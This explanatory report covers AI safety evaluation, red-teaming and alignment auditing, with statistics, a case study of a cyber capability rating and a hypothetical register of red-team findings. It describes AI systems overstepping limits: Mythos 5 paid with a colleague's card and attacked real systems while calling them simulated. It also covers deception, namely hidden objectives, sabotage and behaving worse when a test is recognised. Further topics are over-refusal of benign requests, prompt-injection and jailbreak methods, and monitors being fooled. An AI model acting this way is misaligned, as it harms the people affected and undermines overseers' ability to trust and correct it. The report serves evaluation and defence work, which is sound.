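where n is the number of attempts, m the number of runs per scenario and r the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts are worth about 77, and the bound rises to nearly 4%. Another hundred runs of the same scenarios would help much less than ten new scenarios would.

Failures in deployment also tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because when one user finds a wording that defeats a safeguard, others can copy it. The bound doesn't cover tasks unlike those in the test, or a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test. Graders also miss some failures. If Heron's grader catches only half of the real ones, the upper bound doubles to 2%.

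Small samples also make successes uncertain. Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges (45%) in one of OpenAI's cyber tests, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 65%. That interval assumes the 22 challenges are a fair sample of the targets that matter, which they may not be.

### How OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It based this on experts' assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*).

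A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. "Hardened" means strongly defended.

OpenAI began with automated tests. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and used that to take control of the program.

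OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days. This is stronger evidence because the model cannot have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. The results of four other tests are below. Irregular ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, and OpenAI ran the other two.

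| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Reverse-engineer programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Break into real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks, average success rate | 59% | 27% |

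These scores show that Astra was much better than its predecessor, but most of them do not directly test the threshold, which concerns unaided attacks on well-defended systems. To test this, OpenAI relied on its own security experts, who gave Astra a goal, source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, then supervised it without offering ideas or steering its research.

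After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The first result alone would not have met the criterion, which is a good reason to check a success before reporting it. In a separate exercise, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to gain privileges it should not have had.

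Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic results. In tests on real systems with no planted flaws, Astra found and exploited several zero-days but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. It solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite, and OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both accounts can be true, because the targets differed and the computing power and time may have differed too.

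OpenAI's case is weakest on the word "many". The company describes two successful attacks on hardened targets, a browser and an operating system, and withheld the product names because some systems may still be unpatched. Outsiders cannot check how hard the targets were or how many others Astra failed against. Still, calling Astra Critical on this evidence was reasonable. Browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in wide use, and the newer V8 test also supports the rating. If the rating was mistaken, the main harm was unnecessary delay and restriction, whereas a rating that was too low could have put a dangerous tool on general sale.

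### Testing Astra's safeguards

OpenAI learned from the capability result how much protection Astra needed. To test how well Astra refused harmful requests, the company assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it should refuse. Attacker models had generated the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI kept one attacker out of Astra's training and used it to write half the prompts, so that Astra could not do well merely by having learned that attacker's patterns. It then ran Astra on the prompts without the classifiers used in the public product.

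Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its most robust frontier model so far. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, as OpenAI partly acknowledges, because the prompts were chosen for beating older models, which lowers those models' scores. The test also measures only the model's own refusals. The 8.5% of jailbreaks that got through would still have met the classifiers, and how many got past those would depend on whether the same wordings work against both the model and the classifiers. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

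A fixed set of prompts also cannot adapt to what the model does. In another test, attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, as real attackers would. When they were allowed n attacks, OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it withstood all n.

Safeguards also have to let harmless requests through. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with biology safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it also wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. Reporting only the first result would hide the increase in wrongful refusals. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff with Opus 5.5. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked to reduce its classifiers' false alarms.

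Developers cannot assume that any of these results will hold for the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that jailbreak resistance had got worse in testing and that the company responded by adjusting the model's refusals for high-risk requests. After a change like that, the developer needs to test the model again on both harmful and harmless requests.

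### Too little time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months, and that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was then preparing to release. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and Heidecke, then head of Safety Systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

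Both claims could be right. Automation makes tests faster to run, but people still have to work out why a score looks odd, repair the test and run it again. The browser exercise with Astra took 41 hours of model time. A team with three days could have run it once, but would have had little time left to discover that the first target was the wrong version.

More recent evidence suggests that outside testers still get little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but said this was not substantial evidence in either direction, because the testing period was short and the model was often aware of being tested. AISI also had limited time and could not complete some of its planned work on how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving. OpenAI published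 both caveats on the day of the release.

People inside the company had more time. Almost four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra's cyber capability and the launch, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development during that period. This was well short of the six months reported for GPT-4, but the Astra case is not simply an example of testing getting shorter. The gap between what insiders and outsiders can do may now be a larger problem than the length of testing.

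When time runs out, the team needs a rule for unfinished work. OpenAI's tests showed GPT-5.5 pretending to be human and giving overconfident answers more often. The company suspected false positives and planned to investigate after the release. Mowshowitz argued that a developer without time to investigate a flawed test should assume the worst case. That rule would sometimes delay a sound model because of a bad test, but it gives managers who want to launch a reason to fund better tests. Under the opposite rule, they would have a reason to leave doubts unresolved.

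### Writing the report

The evaluators' report should let a reader who was not involved repeat their reasoning. For Heron, it would include the threat model, the criterion and the date it was fixed, the version tested and its safeguards, the elicitation budget, and the number of tasks removed or rescored after the transcript review. It would also list tests that the team planned but did not finish. Some details have to stay private. OpenAI wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards for its Safety Advisory Group and leadership, and published a summary without the parts that might help attackers.

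A published report also needs a way to correct mistakes. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of Astra's system card. On 9 September it added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had run them with the wrong configuration. By then, the scores and the model had been public for 19 days. If OpenAI had made the same kind of error in a test tied to a capability threshold, it would have found out only after making the decision that depended on the result.

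## Running a red team and getting its findings fixed

Unlike a safety evaluation, which produces scores, a red-team exercise produces a list of faults that somebody has to repair. Suppose Heron's developer plans to sell an assistant that reads a customer's email, opens files and drafts replies. The developer gives its red team six weeks to attack the product before release. The team reports 40 findings, and a month later the developer wants to announce that it has fixed most of them.

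### Setting the target

The team could attack Heron itself, the safeguards around it, the finished email assistant, or the research infrastructure the developer uses to train and test its models. An exercise aimed at one can easily miss faults in another. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team attacked a video-processing product and found an outdated component that would have let someone reach internal resources with a malicious video file. Conversations with the model would not have revealed this flaw. Research infrastructure also needs testing. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* listed regular automated security testing of that infrastructure among the company's plans.

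Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. For the email assistant, the worst harm might be an outsider obtaining a customer's private files. One likely route is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an incoming email. The red team can save time by skipping attacks that depend on abilities the model lacks. For example, a small model that cannot read a certain encoding will not follow instructions written in it.

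The team also has to decide what kind of user to imitate, and that user need not be hostile. Microsoft's red-teamers have played users in distress to see how a chatbot responds. They also asked an image generator for ordinary office scenes, 50 times per prompt, and counted how often it drew the boss as a man and the secretary as a woman. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

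### Choosing the attackers

The developer's own staff know the system and can start early, but they may lack specialised knowledge. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company worked over the year with ten outside firms that had general red-teaming expertise, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialised in severe risks such as biological and cyber weapons. Its own AI red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, compared with just over 80 between 2021 and October 2024.

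Microsoft has also given unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, as it announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The money supports independent research and does not oblige anyone to test Microsoft's products. A separate part of the programme is meant to bring specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack directly into exercises.

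OpenAI has used outside experts to red-team products as well as models. In a case study based on OpenAI's documents, ControlPlane describes how these experts attacked Operator, a web-browsing agent, in a simulated desktop environment. OpenAI used their findings to adjust the model's refusals while the testing was still under way.

Bounty hunters are paid for results, so the rules of the bounty largely determine what they look for. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biological safety questions. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), only the model in the Codex Desktop app was in scope, so the bounty gave nobody a financial reason to look for the same weakness in ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recommends combining bounties with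 outside expert teams, because bounties bring in many varied reports and expert teams are better at finding subtle faults.

### Comparing human and automated attackers

Developers can also use other AI models as attackers, but until recently the evidence suggested that they were a poor substitute for people. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reproduces a review of an earlier study in which humans and automated methods attacked the same open-source defences. Against three of the defences, humans succeeded in 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of cases, compared with 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% for all the automated methods combined. A developer that saw only the automated results would have thought that the first two defences stopped at least 90% of attacks.

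*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) reported the opposite result for prompt injection. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models because, according to OpenAI's summary, existing red-teaming methods had become a bottleneck. During training, GPT-Red was rewarded for each valid, successful attack, while a varied group of defending models were rewarded for resisting attacks and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

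To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, removed the human contestants' attacks, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans with a single attempt and better when it could try out drafts on the target. GPT-Red did best. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also tricked the AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

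The two sets of results are hard to compare because they involve different kinds of attack, and GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than the older automated methods. The human figures also depend on who took part. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open contests attract beginners and people who submit the same attack repeatedly, so the average contestant may not represent a skilled attacker. It adds that an automated attempt costs far less than a human one. Anthropic's more recent comparison uses the best bounty submissions instead of an average. Its automated system matched or beat them, though only against one kind of classifier.

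Automated attackers now seem better at searching a problem that people have already defined. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. In training, GPT-Red did not choose its own goals or where in the target's material to place its attack. For the email assistant, people could therefore choose the harms and scenarios, and an automated attacker could explore each one in depth.

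People also still need to judge many of the results, because if an automated judge is wrong, a faster attacker will only produce mistaken findings faster. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model can reliably recognise hate speech but is less dependable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) lists its own reliance on automated judges as a limitation.

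### Agreeing access and limits

More access usually means more findings per hour. From May 2025, the UK's AISI tested the safeguards against using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers had access to unreleased safeguard prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the monitoring models' chain of thought. OpenAI also turned off the account bans that would have interrupted a persistent attacker. Anthropic gave AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), direct access to its classifiers' scores, so the testers could see how close each attempt came to evading detection.

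Developers often provide CAISI with models that have fewer safeguards or none, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing both before and after release.

But some findings depend on the extra access. OpenAI says some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for a malicious user to reach. The team should therefore record the access it had for each finding. Otherwise, the product's engineers may dismiss a serious fault as unrealistic or spend weeks on one that no outsider could exploit.

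Attackers also need rules about what they may change. In training, GPT-Red could alter only one tool's response or a few unimportant files, and automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these limits. Without such checks, an automated attacker may learn to succeed by changing things a real outsider could not. On the email assistant, for example, an outsider can write an incoming message but cannot edit the developer's instructions to Heron.

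Other limits protect the public. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, beyond the scope of their task. It had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests. Heron's red team should use invented mailboxes and name someone who can stop the exercise at any time. Red-teamers need some protection too, because the work can expose them to a lot of disturbing material. Microsoft's team recommends letting them step away when they need to.

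### Attacking and grading the findings

A red team does well to start with simple attacks, which real attackers prefer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these often work as well as attacks that use mathematical optimisation, which take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model. The team can then combine the weaknesses it finds.

A red team's severity grades should stay provisional until the exercise is over, because flaws that seem minor separately can be serious in combination. In July 2025 CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the agent's computer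 session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

The team should set the severity scale before the attacks begin, as with an evaluation's criterion. Otherwise, people may argue a "critical" finding down to "medium" to protect a launch date. Microsoft's standing scale, its "bug bar", defines severity levels for common AI security flaws and for harmful content. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's response. Their employer, Scale AI, sells this kind of work, but the advice is sensible because a dangerous request that yields only textbook facts is less serious than one that yields a working tool. The paper also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because most people who ask a model for security help are defenders.

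For the email assistant, the team could grade each finding by how much harm the attack could do, what access it required and how often it worked.

### Why a count of successes is not a failure rate

Suppose Heron's attackers make 2,000 attempts and 120 succeed. This does not mean that the assistant will mishandle 6% of its customers' emails, because the attackers chose messages that were likely to cause trouble, abandoned approaches that failed and varied the ones that worked. If they spent another week repeating their best attack, the percentage would rise without any change in the assistant.

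Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI tested 22 models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. All 22 models were vulnerable, which is more informative than the rate of about 3.4 harmful behaviours per 100 attempts. That rate is neither the chance of harm in an ordinary conversation nor the chance that a determined attacker will eventually succeed.

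Success rates can also differ because researchers count different things. *AutoRed* (2025) uses the share of harmful requests that produce a harmful response, while Wallace and colleagues, in one experiment, use the share of test cases in which at least one attack works. If a red team makes 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios and succeeds exactly once in eight of them, its success rate is 0.8% per attempt and 80% per scenario. Both figures are correct, but a developer could report only the one that suits it.

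A successful attack shows that someone with the stated access could exploit a weakness. If the potential harm is severe, that may be enough to require a fix. Repeating the attacks under the same conditions can also show whether a new model is harder to break. On the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low rate may partly be specific to this attacker. On the other hand, the test left out the protections that would surround the model in a real product, which made attacks more likely to succeed.

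A fixed set of prompts allows comparisons between developers. Oathout and colleagues report that the leading open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) broke their rules in its responses to 44% of 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. These figures rank the models by how they respond to requests for misuse but don't measure how common such requests are.

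The effort a successful attack took is often the most useful thing a red team can measure. Towards the end of its work with OpenAI, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that defeated the full system, and it triggered many moderation flags during the search, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that, because no system is impossible to break, developers should aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth.

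Extensive red-teaming that finds few problems does not guarantee that a system is safe. An OpenAI spokesperson put the red-teaming of GPT-5 at about 5,000 hours, yet at least three groups of researchers claimed to have got past its safeguards, SC Media reported. In its own account, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours on biological safeguards in particular, so the researchers may have attacked something that had received less attention. To estimate how often the email assistant fails in ordinary use, the developer would need a sample of ordinary tasks, like the past employee tasks on which OpenAI tested Astra.

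### Assigning and making the repairs

Each finding then needs an owner and a deadline. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to address them. This makes sense because different findings need different kinds of fixes. For example, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to product changes, better usage policy enforcement or further classifier training.

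Ordinary software companies already have a routine for getting findings fixed. In an account of security testing on its own code, Microsoft writes that each finding gets an owner, an assessment of urgency and a place in one of the company's regular security updates. A harmful answer from Heron is harder to assign, because the cause may lie partly in its training, partly in a filter and partly in the product's design. Several teams may have to work on the fix, but one person should still be responsible for the whole finding. Otherwise, each team may wait for the others.

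How soon a finding can be fixed depends on the kind of repair it needs. OpenAI fixed the faults that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Fixing a weakness in the model's behaviour may have to wait for the next training run, in which case the developer needs a temporary measure, such as preventing the assistant from opening attachments.

Owners also have to decide how general the repair should be. Government testers got past an early version of Anthropic's classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, one method that works on many harmful requests, which disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address that whole class of attack. In its account, Anthropic credits the attacks to the government teams and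 the repairs to "our technical team". It does not mention its Frontier Red Team, so that team's role, if any, is unclear.

A fix can also cause new problems. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, it started with the bare model, added filters, attacked it again and added more detectors for what still got through. It then found that the model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, so it made its filter more sensitive. This also blocked some harmless images, which Microsoft accepted because children were involved.

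### Attacking again

The simplest retest repeats the original attack. *Responsible AI in 2026* describes how Microsoft's RAMPART tool turns red-team findings into repeatable tests, so that a later update cannot bring back an old fault unnoticed. But an engineer can pass such a test by blocking only the wording it uses.

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows how much the result of a retest depends on the attacks used. The model resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 contest. OpenAI had also kept whole types of task and some of GPT-Red's attacks out of training, including the stronger half of one set. On these, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although grading errors may account for some of the failures. A developer that retested with only the contest attacks could have concluded that the problem was solved.

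One retry is rarely enough, because models do not respond the same way every time. Suppose an attack works half the time, as CAISI's did, and the repair has no effect. A single retry will still fail half the time, and the owner may wrongly conclude that the repair worked. The chance that five independent retries all fail is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If the original attack worked only one time in ten, the team would need 29 failed retries to reach similar confidence, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. The register should therefore include each attack's original success rate.

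### A register of 40 findings

Feffer and Sinha (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A register of findings offers some protection against this if it separates claimed fixes from verified ones. In the invented example, Heron's developer has 40 findings on its register one month after the exercise. Owners have marked 25 as fixed, and the red team has retested 18 of those and found that 14 of the fixes held.

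| Severity | Found | Marked fixed | Retested | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| High | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Medium | 14 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Low | 12 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 18 | 14 |

The developer would be wrong to announce that it has fixed 25 of the 40 findings, or about 62%, because four of those repairs failed their retest. It could say that it has shown 14 to be fixed, or 35%. If all seven untested repairs work, the total is 21, or 52.5%, which is the most it can be. If they hold at the same rate as the tested ones, about 19 findings are fixed, or just under half. This estimate may be too high if owners offered their most reliable repairs for retesting first.

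The results are worse for the more severe findings. Only three of the 14 rated critical or high have a repair that held. Low-severity faults are often easier to repair, so the overall percentage can rise quickly while the dangerous ones remain unrepaired. A manager who judges teams by the number of findings they close will probably encourage this.

A useful report would count the findings at each severity level that are open, repaired but not retested, confirmed fixed, and reopened after failing a retest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the government testing describe individual findings and repairs but don't give these totals, so readers can see that the testing led to real improvements but not how much work remained.

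### Who may close a finding

Bullwinkel and colleagues separate the people who find faults from those who fix them, but do not say who decides that a fix is good enough. The two companies' accounts of the government tests also leave this out.

The owner of a finding should be able to mark it as repaired, but only a successful retest by someone else should close it, because the owner is the person who most wants it closed. For the email assistant, letting owners close findings would have left four faults in the product that everybody believed were gone. Ideally, the retester should also be someone other than the red-teamer who found the fault, who may try the same approach again and miss a simple variation.

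This gives the red team considerable power over the launch, and the team will sometimes be wrong. For example, it may grade a finding as critical because an attack worked with account bans turned off, when in practice the attacker would have lost access after the second attempt. The owner needs a way to challenge the grade, and someone has to settle the dispute.

That person should not be the product manager whose launch depends on the decision. The head of safety is a reasonable choice for most findings, but a dispute over a critical finding should go to whoever decides on the release. Anyone who overrules the red team should record the reason, the temporary protections in place and a date to review the decision. The red team should be able to add its objection to the record. The finding then stays in the register as an accepted risk, and the developer cannot count it as fixed.

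Reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct warnings about its training environments as false alarms, which suggests that a second person should also check decisions to dismiss red-team findings or lower their grades. With only 40 findings, that person could reread every such decision in an afternoon.

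## Auditing a model's alignment separately from training it

An alignment audit investigates whether a trained model has unwanted aims or habits, such as deceiving its users or ignoring the limits of a task. If Heron's trainers run the audit, they are judging their own work, like an engineer who closes a red-team finding on their own product. But auditors who know nothing about the training may not know where to look.

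### How a score can improve when the behaviour does not

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says the company uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy and what the next round of safety training should focus on. The second use is sensible, but it can make a test less informative. Once the trainers know that Heron fails a test about deleting files without permission, they will write training tasks about deleting files. Heron may then pass the test and still wipe a customer's database. Anthropic acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built.

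A score can also improve without any training on the test. In an invented example, the trainers produce ten versions of Heron, all of which misbehave in 10% of situations, and run each on 200 test scenarios. Chance alone will spread the scores, with a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

The best of ten such scores is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. The trainers would therefore pick a version that appears to misbehave only 6.7% of the time but would probably misbehave in about 10% of 200 new scenarios. This can happen without cheating, even if the trainers never see the scenarios, because they only need to see the scores and choose the best one.

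### What auditors and trainers need from each other

The case for keeping auditors close to training is that training often contains the best clues. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, on some tasks with mock websites and applications, its Mythos 5 model acted recklessly or dishonestly and justified this by saying that the setting was simulated. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that this was only a sandbox. Anthropic found such behaviour in about 0.025% of training episodes, mostly in a group of computer-use tasks where a fault had made the intended solution unavailable.

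An auditor who had read those episodes could have asked what Mythos 5 would do if it mistook a real system for a simulated one, a question that someone who saw only the finished model would have had to think of on their own.

Auditors also need the trainers' help to find out what causes a fault. Anthropic, for example, resumed Mythos 5's training from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning and found that extra alignment tasks reduced biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. An outside auditor with access only to the released model could have measured its score but could not have found the remedy.

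### Keeping the tests secret but the training open

Most of the conflict goes away if information flows mainly from the trainers to the auditors. Heron's auditors could read the training data, the graders and the transcripts, but the trainers would not see the auditors' scenarios. If the auditors found a fault, they would describe the kind of behaviour to the trainers, give them a few examples, and keep the other examples for the retest.

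Keeping the scenarios secret does not solve the selection problem, because trainers who submit ten versions and receive ten scores can still pick one that scored well by luck. The auditors therefore need a reserve of scenarios that they use only once, on the version the developer intends to release. If that version fails and the trainers repair it, the auditors need a fresh reserve. This takes a lot of work, but results from a test that was already used to choose the model are poor evidence about it.

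Separate managers also matter, for the same reason as with embedded evaluators. Developers can also separate the people who write a report from those who review it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act harmfully on their own. Two other Anthropic employees and METR reviewed the report. Naming the reviewers shows who checked the work, though internal reviewers still work for the same company as the people they review.

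Outside reviewers are more independent but may see much less information. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers could not check its claims against the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

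An auditor can work for an outside organisation and still have access inside the developer. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so a current model would find this much harder. The researcher probably could not have established either point from a description of the monitors alone.

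### The blind auditing experiment

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors can find an aim deliberately hidden in a model. They first trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that the documents described but the training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

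Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies. The three teams with fuller access found the hidden aim, and the fourth did not. The successful teams searched the training data, provoked the model into behaviour that hinted at its aim, and examined its internal activity, a method called interpretability.

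This is good evidence that auditors can be separate from the trainers and succeed if they have enough access. It is weaker evidence about which kind of access matters, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, and its failure may partly reflect its skill or luck. The experiment was also easier for auditors than real work is, because the researchers had put documents describing the supposed errors into the training data. An unwanted habit in a commercial model may instead come from thousands of tasks that contain no description of it.

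Later work listed by Anthropic addresses some of these limits. In July 2025 its researchers reported that AI agents could uncover hidden goals and build evaluations of their own. In December they released an open-source copy of the original test model so others could practise on it. AuditBench, from March 2026, has 56 models with different implanted behaviours, so researchers can compare auditing methods without relying on a single case. In another study, Anthropic found that its pre-release audit could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly, though a model that hides its intentions would be a harder test.

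Researchers can score an auditor in all these studies because they planted the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Before a real release, nobody knows what an audit should find, so it can't be scored this way.

### A pre-release audit in autumn 2026

Anthropic's audits now rely heavily on AI models. An automated auditor sets up a situation, writes the messages that the audited model receives and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Petri is the public version of this tool, but Anthropic uses a more complex one internally and reports the results in every system card. Model graders then score the transcripts for particular faults. This lets a small staff examine far more behaviour than they could by reading transcripts themselves, but the results depend on the choice of scenarios and on graders that may make mistakes.

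The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, includes a further check of the transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator uses interpretability tools to look for signs of what the model is internally representing in each transcript. A judge then scores each possible state, such as treating the situation as a test, from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator's readings connect the state to a concrete choice the model made. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that reach 6.

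Anthropic runs this audit itself, and its September account does not make clear whether the people who choose the scenarios report separately from those who train the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses the alignment assessment as one of four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is unlikely. The others include experience with earlier models and an examination of the training processes. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

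### When the model recognises the test

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages probably exclude cases where a model recognised the test but the investigator saw no effect on its choices, so recognition itself may be more common.

cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is a strong one, because the same audit result can mean quite different things. Suppose Heron misbehaves in 2% of audit runs and recognises the test in 40% of them. If a is the share of runs in which it recognises the test, the overall rate is

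a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not).

If Heron behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, its misbehaviour rate in the remaining runs must be 2% ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3%, and the audit understates the danger. If it misbehaves only when it recognises a test, the rate is 5% in those runs and zero in the others, and the audit seems to overstate the danger.

Anthropic's recent tests suggest that models may behave worse when they think they are being tested, whereas people usually worry that they will behave better. In a simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This would be fairly reassuring if a model could always tell a simulation from the real world, but a model that behaves badly only in tests is still dangerous if it mistakes its real work for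 a test. In the summer's worst incident, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly saying that they were simulated.

Auditors can try to make the tests harder for models to recognise. In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers updated Petri with 70 new scenarios and better safeguards against models recognising the test. In March they published the realism win rate, which measures how easily audit transcripts can be distinguished from real use, and tested the effect of giving the automated auditor resources from real deployments. Language models usually play the people in an audit, and Anthropic notes that their writing can reveal that the situation is simulated.

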